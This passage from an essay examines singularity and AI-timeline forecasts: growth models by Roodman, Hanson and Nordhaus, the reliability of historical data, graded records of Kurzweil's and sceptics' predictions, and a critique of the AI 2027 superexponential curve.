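The population record gives this argument some support, because it suggests that more minds produce faster progress. It contains no information about whether AI can replace people in every necessary task, or whether the gains would outpace the growing difficulty of research. Von Foerster's date of 2026 fell in the middle of an AI boom, but it came from a population curve that had stopped fitting the data three decades earlier.

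### Roodman's model and the year 2047

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person to get 36 figures, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. His model, put informally, is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

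Y is world output. The term s·Y^B is the effect of the economy's size on its own growth, and δ is a constant drift, such as the wearing out of equipment. The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Earlier curve-fitters usually treated each deviation from the curve as a separate error. In Roodman's model, a shock affects everything afterwards, so an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

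Any B above zero gives growth faster than exponential. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means a tenfold rise in output makes the economy grow about three and a half times as fast. He then simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019. Output became infinite in nearly all of them, with a median date of 2047 and a standard error of eight years. He calculated a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output would never become infinite.

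This tiny number measures only the randomness inside the model. It is valid only if the equation is right and stays right, which is the main thing in doubt. Roodman got median dates from 2041 to 2060 with different selections of the output data, and 2175 when he used population instead. The model failed badly on income per person, which hardly changed for millennia and then shot up. In the typical simulation, income per person became infinite by 6600 BC.

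Roodman pointed out that growth was faster than his model predicted during the industrial revolution and has fallen increasingly short of its predictions since 1960. Without the random shocks and the drift, a curve with B at 0.55 that reached infinity in 2047 would have grown by 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and by 9 percent at the end of 2026. Actual world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by less than 4 percent a year, and its growth has not sped up since.

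He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and did not expect output to become infinite. AI might make the economy grow enormously, or growth might destroy something it depends on. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed to zero. He also argued that economists have no natural explanation for steady growth, because their standard models produce it only if they assume it. That is a fair reason not to treat steady growth as a law, but it doesn't make the 2047 date any more likely.

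### One curve or several jumps?

Robin Hanson (2000) modelled the same history of world output as a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate, instead of a hyperbola. In such a sum, a fast-growing component that starts very small has little effect on the total for a long time, but eventually makes up most of it. In his fit, output doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years once they farmed. Growth became much faster again with industry.

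Hanson suggested that if the next mode were faster by a similar factor, it might double the economy in weeks, and that it could arrive within a century. Dividing today's doubling time of about twenty years by 200 gives about five weeks. On this extrapolation from two earlier jumps, a sudden acceleration is possible but not inevitable, and its date is much vaguer than the one a hyperbola gives.

The two accounts predict different patterns of growth between revolutions. If growth rises smoothly with population, it should have kept rising after farming spread. In the figures Kremer used, population rose from 7 million to 50 million between 4000 and 1000 BC, or about 0.066 percent a year. In the first thousand years AD it grew by only 0.044 percent a year, although there were about ten times as many people. Kremer's rule would make the later rate ten times the earlier one, and even Roodman's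 weaker feedback would make it nearly four times as high. The slower growth favours separate jumps, but plagues and collapsing empires in the later period could also explain it under the smooth curve, and Roodman's model includes shocks to account for such events.

### How much of the record is guesswork?

All of this depends on figures that nobody recorded at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Benjamin Garfinkel (2020) concluded that there is "significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates" and less reason to expect an explosion than the curves suggest. He also found that Kremer's model may not predict a hyperbola with a key parameter estimated from more recent data, and that it probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. He discussed the alternative that growth sped up in separate jumps.

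Estimates of world population quickly become less certain further back in time. The error ranges that Roodman took from a climate-modelling database are 1 percent either way for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which means growth of 0.0045 percent a year. If the 10,000 BC figure were 2 million, growth would have been four times as fast, and if it were 6 million, the population would have shrunk.

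The datasets are also not independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces much of the work to one source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison, whose output figures most economists use, drew heavily on the atlas for population before 1500. Kremer used it too, and DeLong (1998) built a million-year series of world output on Kremer's population figures.

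Income figures are worse. DeLong estimated ancient incomes from a relation between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950. His method makes income per person rise between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later figures show a slight fall. Hanson used DeLong's output series, but with different population figures for the remote past, including a population of 500,000 for the period from 1 million to 500,000 years ago. Roodman checked the source of that figure and found that its assumptions about land area and population density give 9.65 million.

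Roodman set income at $400 a year for 10,000 BC and assumed that between known dates it rose and fell with population, so his series shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. To test the effect of errors, he raised all the figures by amounts that reflected their uncertainty, then lowered them all. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors all running in one direction have little effect on the date, but we learn little from it about errors that differ from one date to the next, which could make a series of jumps look smooth or smooth growth look like a series of jumps.

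In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value leads to a singularity if the curve is projected forward. He's right about the mathematics, but a positive B fitted across the whole period could also come from two or three jumps with no feedback in between. *A note on historical economic growth*, which also defends the feedback account, calls the data a reasonable "though ambiguous" fit, which seems about right. No plausible correction to the data would remove the acceleration itself, because population grew by far less than 0.1 percent a year in early prehistory and by 2 percent in the 1960s. The figures for the years between are too poor to establish the shape of the acceleration.

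### Nordhaus's tests

Modern statistics are much better, and the economist William Nordhaus used them to look for early signs of a singularity. He first described his tests in a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, and the final version is Nordhaus (2021).

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his main model, computers and software, which he calls information capital, get cheaper and better at a constant rate. Growth accelerates if firms can substitute them for workers easily enough, because information capital then makes up a growing share of firms' inputs, even though the pace of innovation never changes. If substitution is hard, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. In one simulation, with information capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth took off after about seventy years.

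The working paper contains one test of what people buy and six tests of how firms produce, mostly on American data up to about 2013.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It was slightly lower after 1990 than before | No |
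| Capital's share of national income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | No |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | No |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Software and research gained, though computers lost ground after 1990 | Yes |
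| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | No |

Two of Nordhaus's seven tests were positive, but both showed slow movement. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the pace he measured, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach a similar share. He concluded that a singularity was probably at least a hundred years away.

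Very rapid progress in one industry can occur alongside ordinary growth in the whole economy. People often overlook this, and the first test in the table accounts for it. Suppose computing becomes a thousand times cheaper and people buy five hundred times as much. They then spend half as much on it as before, so further improvements matter less to the economy as a whole.

Nordhaus's dates are less reliable than his test results. He projected that capital's share would keep rising in a straight line, although it might rise faster in an accelerating economy. His data also end before AI systems could do much office work, so they cannot show how easily such systems replace people.

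### What economic totals can show about AI

The productivity test is the simplest to repeat. Output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2.1 percent a year on average since 1947, but by only about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Nordhaus used a stricter measure that also subtracts the contribution of extra capital. The test should be easier to pass using output per hour, which can rise just because firms buy more machines, but the economy still failed it between 2007 and 2019. Those years came before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they don't show the effect of recent AI.

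The split of income between labour and capital is harder to interpret. Nordhaus counted everything except pay and benefits as capital's share, so it includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. He noted that some analysts attribute much of the rise in this share to housing or measurement errors, so computers may explain little of the result even in the test that the economy passed.

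Up-to-date economic totals would show whether an economic singularity had begun, since growth of 20 percent a year would be obvious. It would be much harder to work out from them how much AI had contributed. If productivity grew by 2 percent in some year, it might have grown by 1.5 percent without AI, or by the same 2 percent, and the recorded total would be identical in both cases. Similarly, a fall in labour's share of income need not be due to AI, because profits or rents can rise for reasons unrelated to machines.

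Economic records would also give little warning of a singularity. If AI did 1 percent of the work in an economy and its contribution doubled every year, while everything else grew by 2 percent, total growth in the past year would have been 2.5 percent. A statistician could easily mistake that for an ordinary good year. Growth would be about 4 percent two years later and pass 20 percent in the sixth year. The doubling might well stop before then, for lack of chips or because some work still needed people. To know whether it was likely to continue, an economist would have to measure how much work AI systems were doing and how fast that amount was growing.

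## How have the dated predictions turned out?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, but people on both sides of the dispute have made hundreds of smaller forecasts whose dates have passed. Someone whose method failed on those deserves less trust about 2045. The scores call for caution, because graders have given Kurzweil's forecasts for a single year anything from 30 to 94 percent.

### What goes into a score

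When a prediction is vague, the grader can choose what counts as fulfilling it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A grader will mark this true if a phone in a shirt pocket counts, but false if the computer has to be sewn into the shirt.

Graders also have to decide where one forecast ends and the next begins. In the discussion below Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a volunteer grader gave the example of Kurzweil's prediction that drivers would use intelligent roads mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads stayed conventional. The volunteer had marked the first half false and the second half true. Splitting the passage this way scores it 50 percent instead of wrong, although the correct half only says that local roads would not change. Another reader noted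 that a forecaster can turn one prediction of faster chips into many by predicting faster laptops, faster supercomputers and so on, which will nearly all succeed or fail together.

A forecaster's record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, covers only the loudest public forecasts about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve forecasts and counted one as correct, the forecast that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Loud forecasts tend to be bold, so a list of them will make forecasters look worse than a list of everything they predicted. By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent in Luu's *futurist predictions* because he mostly made very conservative forecasts and bet against other people's bad ones.

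### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has graded the 1999 book twice. In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he told a blogger that it contained 108 forecasts for 2009. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these made up 94 percent of the forecasts. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) had found 147 forecasts in the same book. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, so the entirely and essentially correct forecasts now made up 86 percent.

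He interpreted some forecasts by their exact words and others loosely. He defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eyes by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. He had also written that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted this as correct because music players, cameras and phones are computers too.

John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, thought such loopholes made most of the forecasts almost unfalsifiable. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told a conference that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to fit into clothing and the surroundings. Taken literally, this was wrong. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would replace desktop machines, this was already happening when he spoke, since people could buy a BlackBerry or a Palm smartphone in 2002.

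Rennie also questioned Kurzweil's best-known success. In a book published in 1990, when only about two million people had Internet access, Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals, on which they could look up phone numbers, chat with strangers and buy train tickets. The forecast was therefore less risky by Popper's standard than it looks, though few people in 1990 expected such networks to spread as far as they did.

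Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored the rest. Rennie did choose his examples, so they cannot show how often Kurzweil was wrong. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead had people grade the whole list. He split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the statement numbers in random order. They made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false, and accepted any forecast that had come true by 2011. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded the same statements, but not in random order.

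In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent were rated true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, with the rest undecided.

| Grader | Year forecast | Forecasts counted | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|
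| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

Luu was stricter still, and gave Kurzweil 7 percent on a different list of forecasts, taken from Wikipedia.

These scores are hard to interpret because nobody wrote a competing list in 1999. Armstrong judged that even 30 percent was far better than chance, because many of the forecasts were quite specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Luu's grades for other forecasters support the view that Kurzweil was acceptable. On the same strict standard, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent, the futurist Patrick Dixon got 10 percent, and Steve Yegge, a programmer writing about his own industry, got 50 percent. Luu found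 that the weaker forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and rarely studied their own mistakes.

Kurzweil's predictions about software were more accurate than those about virtual reality. All the volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 agreed that phone calls did not routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. He also expected computers to run on carbon nanotubes, but they still run on silicon. On software, one reader of Armstrong's first study noted in 2020 that automatic captions, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived, mostly within the previous few years. The reader added that forecasters in 1999 would have dismissed some of these ideas.

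Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but ten years early. In that case, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true in 2029. If progress takes twice as long as he thinks, they should be true in 2039. Both versions are testable, but a late success would only weakly support Kurzweil, because his main claim is about timing. Two of the failed forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true within months because of a pandemic, not because of accelerating returns.

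Kurzweil considers his graphs more important than any list. He wrote in 2010 that computing power per dollar had kept to its curve, and it has kept growing exponentially since. But his law predicts a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, and he had put the doubling time at one year by 2005. Epoch AI, a research institute, later found that the computing power per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that laboratories use for AI, doubled only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. According to Luu, chip engineers already widely expected growth to fall short of a double exponential when Kurzweil was writing.

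Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy fared worse. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that the time people could expect to have left would stop shrinking as they aged. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, eighteen years after his original deadline of 2011.

### The dates still to come

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge's thirty-year deadline for greater-than-human intelligence passed in 2023, though his wider window, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left. AI systems now surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind's managers still needed people to choose research directions and diagnose failures. If that is still true at the end of 2030, Vinge's forecast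 will have failed by his own wording.

Kurzweil's main forecast for this decade is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. He has an open $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a human persona. The participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet requires a harder test, in which three judges each question every candidate for two hours.

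Kurzweil's 1999 forecast was risky, and it now looks likely to be about right. He was wrong about how it would come true, because he expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain first. By Lakatos's standard, he deserves credit for predicting a new fact, but his theory deserves less of that credit.

### What experts can tell about the date

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined how well people forecast the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

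They had theoretical reasons to expect poor results. Experts do well at tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, but people predicting the arrival of a machine that does not exist get no such feedback.

The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, but the most common was that human-level AI was roughly twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 were spread out in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else about the date. The data support this, but they do not show that the remaining predictions are wrong, because forecasters who keep saying "twenty years" could be wrong for decades and still be right eventually if human-level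 AI arrives.

They also tested the suspicion that people predict the event for the end of their own lives, in time to be saved by it. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12, or 22 percent, had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compares forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait. If everyone picked the year of their own death, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

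The suspicion may still be right about mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). Pattie Maes of MIT reportedly found that public predictions of it tended to fall around the forecaster's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data. Wishful thinking would also be more natural about uploading than about intelligent machines, because uploading might save someone's life, which an intelligent machine would not necessarily do.

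Predicted dates also vary with who makes the prediction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the same collection, shows that researchers working on artificial general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and that people who volunteered a public prediction gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. A list of published forecasts will lean early because enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer them.

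Experts have moved their dates closer in the past few years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and the date by which the researchers gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, partly by comparison with the brain, and how soon anyone could afford it. Her median date was in the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the original date as no longer plausible, even though she was right that more computation would drive progress. According to the article, the current debate mostly covers dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

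### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made fewer dated forecasts, so they are harder to prove wrong. But in his 2012 chapter, Modis used S-curves to predict when several trends would level off, and enough time has passed to check three of those predictions.

**The Internet.** He put the ceiling on Internet use at 72 percent of the population in the United States and not much above 67 percent in the European Union. Elsewhere, he expected use to rise from 18 percent to 33 percent within ten years and then pause for about a decade. He took these figures from a 2005 article, so the ten years ended in either 2015 or 2022. Use did not pause. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 5.5 billion people, or 68 percent of the world, were online in 2024. Even if that included every US and EU resident, about 64 percent of everyone else was online. In the United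 States and the European Union, the share is above 90 percent.

**American economic growth.** Modis predicted that growth would progressively slow from 2013. Official figures show average growth of about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.7 percent from 2022 to 2024, after the pandemic and the rebound. This is slower than in the second half of the twentieth century, but growth has neither kept slowing, as Modis predicted, nor accelerated, as Kurzweil's view would suggest.

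**Moore's law.** Modis expected at most an eightfold increase in transistors per chip before a ceiling in the late 2020s. The newest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson of 2012, had 3.1 billion, which would put the ceiling at about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion. Doubling every two years would have produced 99 billion, so the old trend was much closer than Modis's S-curve. The H100 is a different kind of chip from the Intel processors Modis counted, but that hardly explains a threefold gap. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end even earlier, before 2020, and a new technology to replace it.

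Modis had earlier successes with the same method. While others feared far worse, he used data up to 1988 to predict, correctly, that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 percent of American deaths in the 1990s. S-curves work well once growth has visibly begun to slow, but before then the height of the ceiling is mostly guesswork.

Both of his forecasts from the milestone data failed. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033, but by 2025 he already counted AI as one. The exponential curve, which he offered to show what Kurzweil's followers should expect, implied a new milestone every six days by 2022.

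In *In the Year 9595*, Shermer (2012), the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, made a much-quoted joke about forecasts of the Singularity: "we are 10 years away … and always will be." Armstrong and Sotala's data partly support this, though with twenty years instead of ten. If the line were literally true, the expected date would recede as fast as time passes, but since 2020 expected dates have come closer. Shermer also wrote in the column that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, because scientists did not understand how even a roundworm thinks. They still don't fully understand it, but without that knowledge engineers have built machines that write software and prove theorems. Machines that match people in everything could still be centuries away, though few specialists would now predict that.

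The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports a better score. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he wrote that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. He also predicted that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027. Like Kurzweil, Marcus graded his own predictions, and forecasts that something spectacular won't happen next year are usually safe. He was wrong to dismiss a bold forecast about AI in mathematics in 2025 as "pure fantasy".

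Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and another sceptic, set a better example. On 1 January 2018 he published long tables of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year's Day since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed. He retired the tables later in 2026, when few dates remained. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he admitted that many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018.

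### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In the most recent scoring, people who expected fast progress did better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have made their forecasts quite accurate.

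| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

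Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

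Todd offers two explanations for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how test scores rise. When a system improves steadily, a low score may double at each step, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large an advance as one from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who expects two more points each time will forecast scores that are far too low.

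This is good evidence against the common complaint that AI forecasts are mostly hype, but it covers a single period. Test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend on the same underlying models, so the forecasters' four mistakes are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If progress had slowed in 2025, the optimists would have been wrong on all four. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, is not a neutral judge, but he published his own errors along with everyone else's.

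### From better machines to a singularity

Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He writes that the first has clearly been correct, and that this makes it more puzzling that growth, jobs and daily life have changed so little.

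In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists, who would no longer be needed. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have US federal approval, but radiologists are still in demand. He explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans. He also knew much less about hospitals than about neural networks, and said he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans.

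Kurzweil's argument needs both kinds of prediction. The record since 2024 supports his premise that progress would continue for decades, at least for AI. But most of the evidence on his next step, from capable technology to a transformed society, is still to come.

It also provides little support for an intelligence explosion in particular. Suppose that in 2024 someone who expected an explosion gave AI a 40 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, while someone who thought AI would soon level off gave it 2 percent. The solution should then multiply an undecided observer's odds on the first view over the second by twenty. But a third person, who expected AI to become brilliant at mathematics while research as a whole sped up only a little, might also have said 40 percent. The solution cannot help the observer choose between the first view and the third. That choice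 would require forecasts about whether progress speeds up without extra staff or chips, and almost none of those have come due.

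## How much of the work has been peer reviewed, and does it matter?

Until more forecasts come due, trust in the case for a Singularity has to depend partly on who has checked it. Scholars usually check work through peer review, and critics are right that the best-known texts about the Singularity did not go through it. This criticism applies less to the work of the past fifteen years, although much of the checking has happened outside journals.

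### From Good's chapter to the Springer volume

Good's 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a series of survey volumes, and there is no sign that a specialist tested his claim about an intelligence explosion before publication. This was less unusual then than it would be now, since even *Nature* did not routinely send papers to outside referees until 1973. Vinge's 1993 paper appeared in symposium proceedings published by NASA, whose name made it look more official than it was, and then, slightly changed, in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

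Kurzweil reached a far larger audience through commercial publishers, who do not normally send books to referees. In his acknowledgements to *The Singularity Is Near*, he thanked experts for reviewing the scientific content. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had published similar forecasts. But Kurzweil picked these reviewers himself and was free to ignore their comments.

Most of the independent scrutiny therefore came after publication. The blogger John Q (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, posted an unfinished review of the book on the group blog Crooked Timber and asked for comments, saying they would improve the final version a lot. In 2006 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* printed reviews by members of its editorial board, including Robert Ayres and Theodore Modis. Modis called the book one of the most serious publications on the subject, but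 described the work of Kurzweil and his followers as "para-science" because they neglected precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. He had kept away from the Singularity's followers because they sounded unscientific, but when the BBC's *Horizon* was thinking of making a programme on the subject, he learned that it considered even his own papers "too speculative".

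The journal had also published the 2002 paper that supplied Kurzweil's milestone data, so the data appeared in a refereed journal before they appeared in a popular book. Peer review did not expose the lists' weaknesses, which Modis disclosed only in his 2006 review of Kurzweil.

Critics tested Chalmers's argument more thoroughly. He published it in 2010 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In 2012 the journal printed 26 responses, including ones by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Robin Hanson and Kurzweil, followed by a reply from Chalmers. His numbered premises helped critics because they could say exactly which one they rejected.

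The editors of the 2012 Springer volume tried to organise a similar exchange from the start. As Eden recounts, they ran conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, and concluded that no proper debate on the merits had yet happened. They then invited nearly every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject to contribute, and asked known critics for short rebuttals.

Printed rebuttals let readers see objections that usually stay in a referee's private report. But nobody can make either side address the strongest point. Kurzweil's reply to Modis, for example, did not address the milestone data. A journal editor, by contrast, can refuse to publish a paper until the author has dealt with an objection.

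The editors also posted abstracts on a blog where anyone could comment. On the blog, Bringsjord and Bringsjord outlined their chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. The one reader who responded wondered whether anybody had commented on any of the other posts, and open review achieves little if nobody comments.

The argument has since moved into leading journals. Nordhaus's economic tests appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, and Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Both are sceptical, while several of the main models on the other side, such as Roodman's and Cotra's, came out as reports for the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. This may be because referees are harder on believers, or just because people who work for a funder have little to gain from a journal article. The funder did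 ask outside economists to review its report on explosive economic growth, and it published the reviews with the reviewers' names.

### What a referee can check

Von Foerster's population forecast passed nearly every test a referee could have applied. A referee for *Science* in 1960 could have confirmed the algebra and the fit to past estimates, but could not have known that population would later diverge from the curve.

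Referees can check whether a conclusion follows from an equation, where the data came from and whether the statistics support the claim. A referee for Kurzweil's book could have asked him to fit a logistic curve as well as an exponential one, and to put a margin of error on the 2045 date. Those changes would have made the forecast easier to judge later, but they would not have shown whether it was true. If two curves fit the past equally well, a referee knows no better than anyone else which one the future will follow.

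Referees check less than they could. They are usually unpaid, spend a few hours on a paper and seldom rerun the author's code. They also let through weak sceptical arguments, such as the 2023 trilemma in *Philosophy & Technology*, which was meant to rule out an intelligence explosion but does not.

Peer review is also slow. Nordhaus's tests took six years to get from working paper to journal. That delay matters little for a study of economic growth since 1948, but a forecast about AI in 2027 could be out of date before a journal accepts it. Most researchers on AI timelines therefore publish preprints (papers released before review), institute reports or posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

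### The case of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. Its main part is a month-by-month story, written up by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story comes with five research supplements and a set of simulations. None of the authors gave 2027 as a median date, but they defended it as plausible. They said hundreds of people had commented on drafts, though some saw only parts. The sceptic Gary Marcus received the full draft. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

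The simulations estimate when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of AI research thirty times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One version starts from METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. This time horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and the forecasters thought it was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40 percent probability each to ordinary exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

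A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked through the code and published a very long critique in June 2025. The most important objection concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after less than four years, whatever its starting value. This is the same kind of mathematical singularity that hyperbolic growth produces. After three years, the ordinary exponential gives a horizon of 64 hours, while the superexponential curve gives almost 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

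When a curve is this steep, large disagreements can have little effect on the forecast date. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks, and the other thought ten years. With the first forecaster's central estimates for everything else, the curve reached the lower threshold in mid-2026 and the higher one at the end of that year. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely arrival year for the superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035.

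The 10 percent figure mattered a great deal, but the forecasters had treated it as exact and given little evidence for it. They suggested that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. That may be true, but nobody had measured it. They also pointed out that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal replied that this weakens their case, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is.

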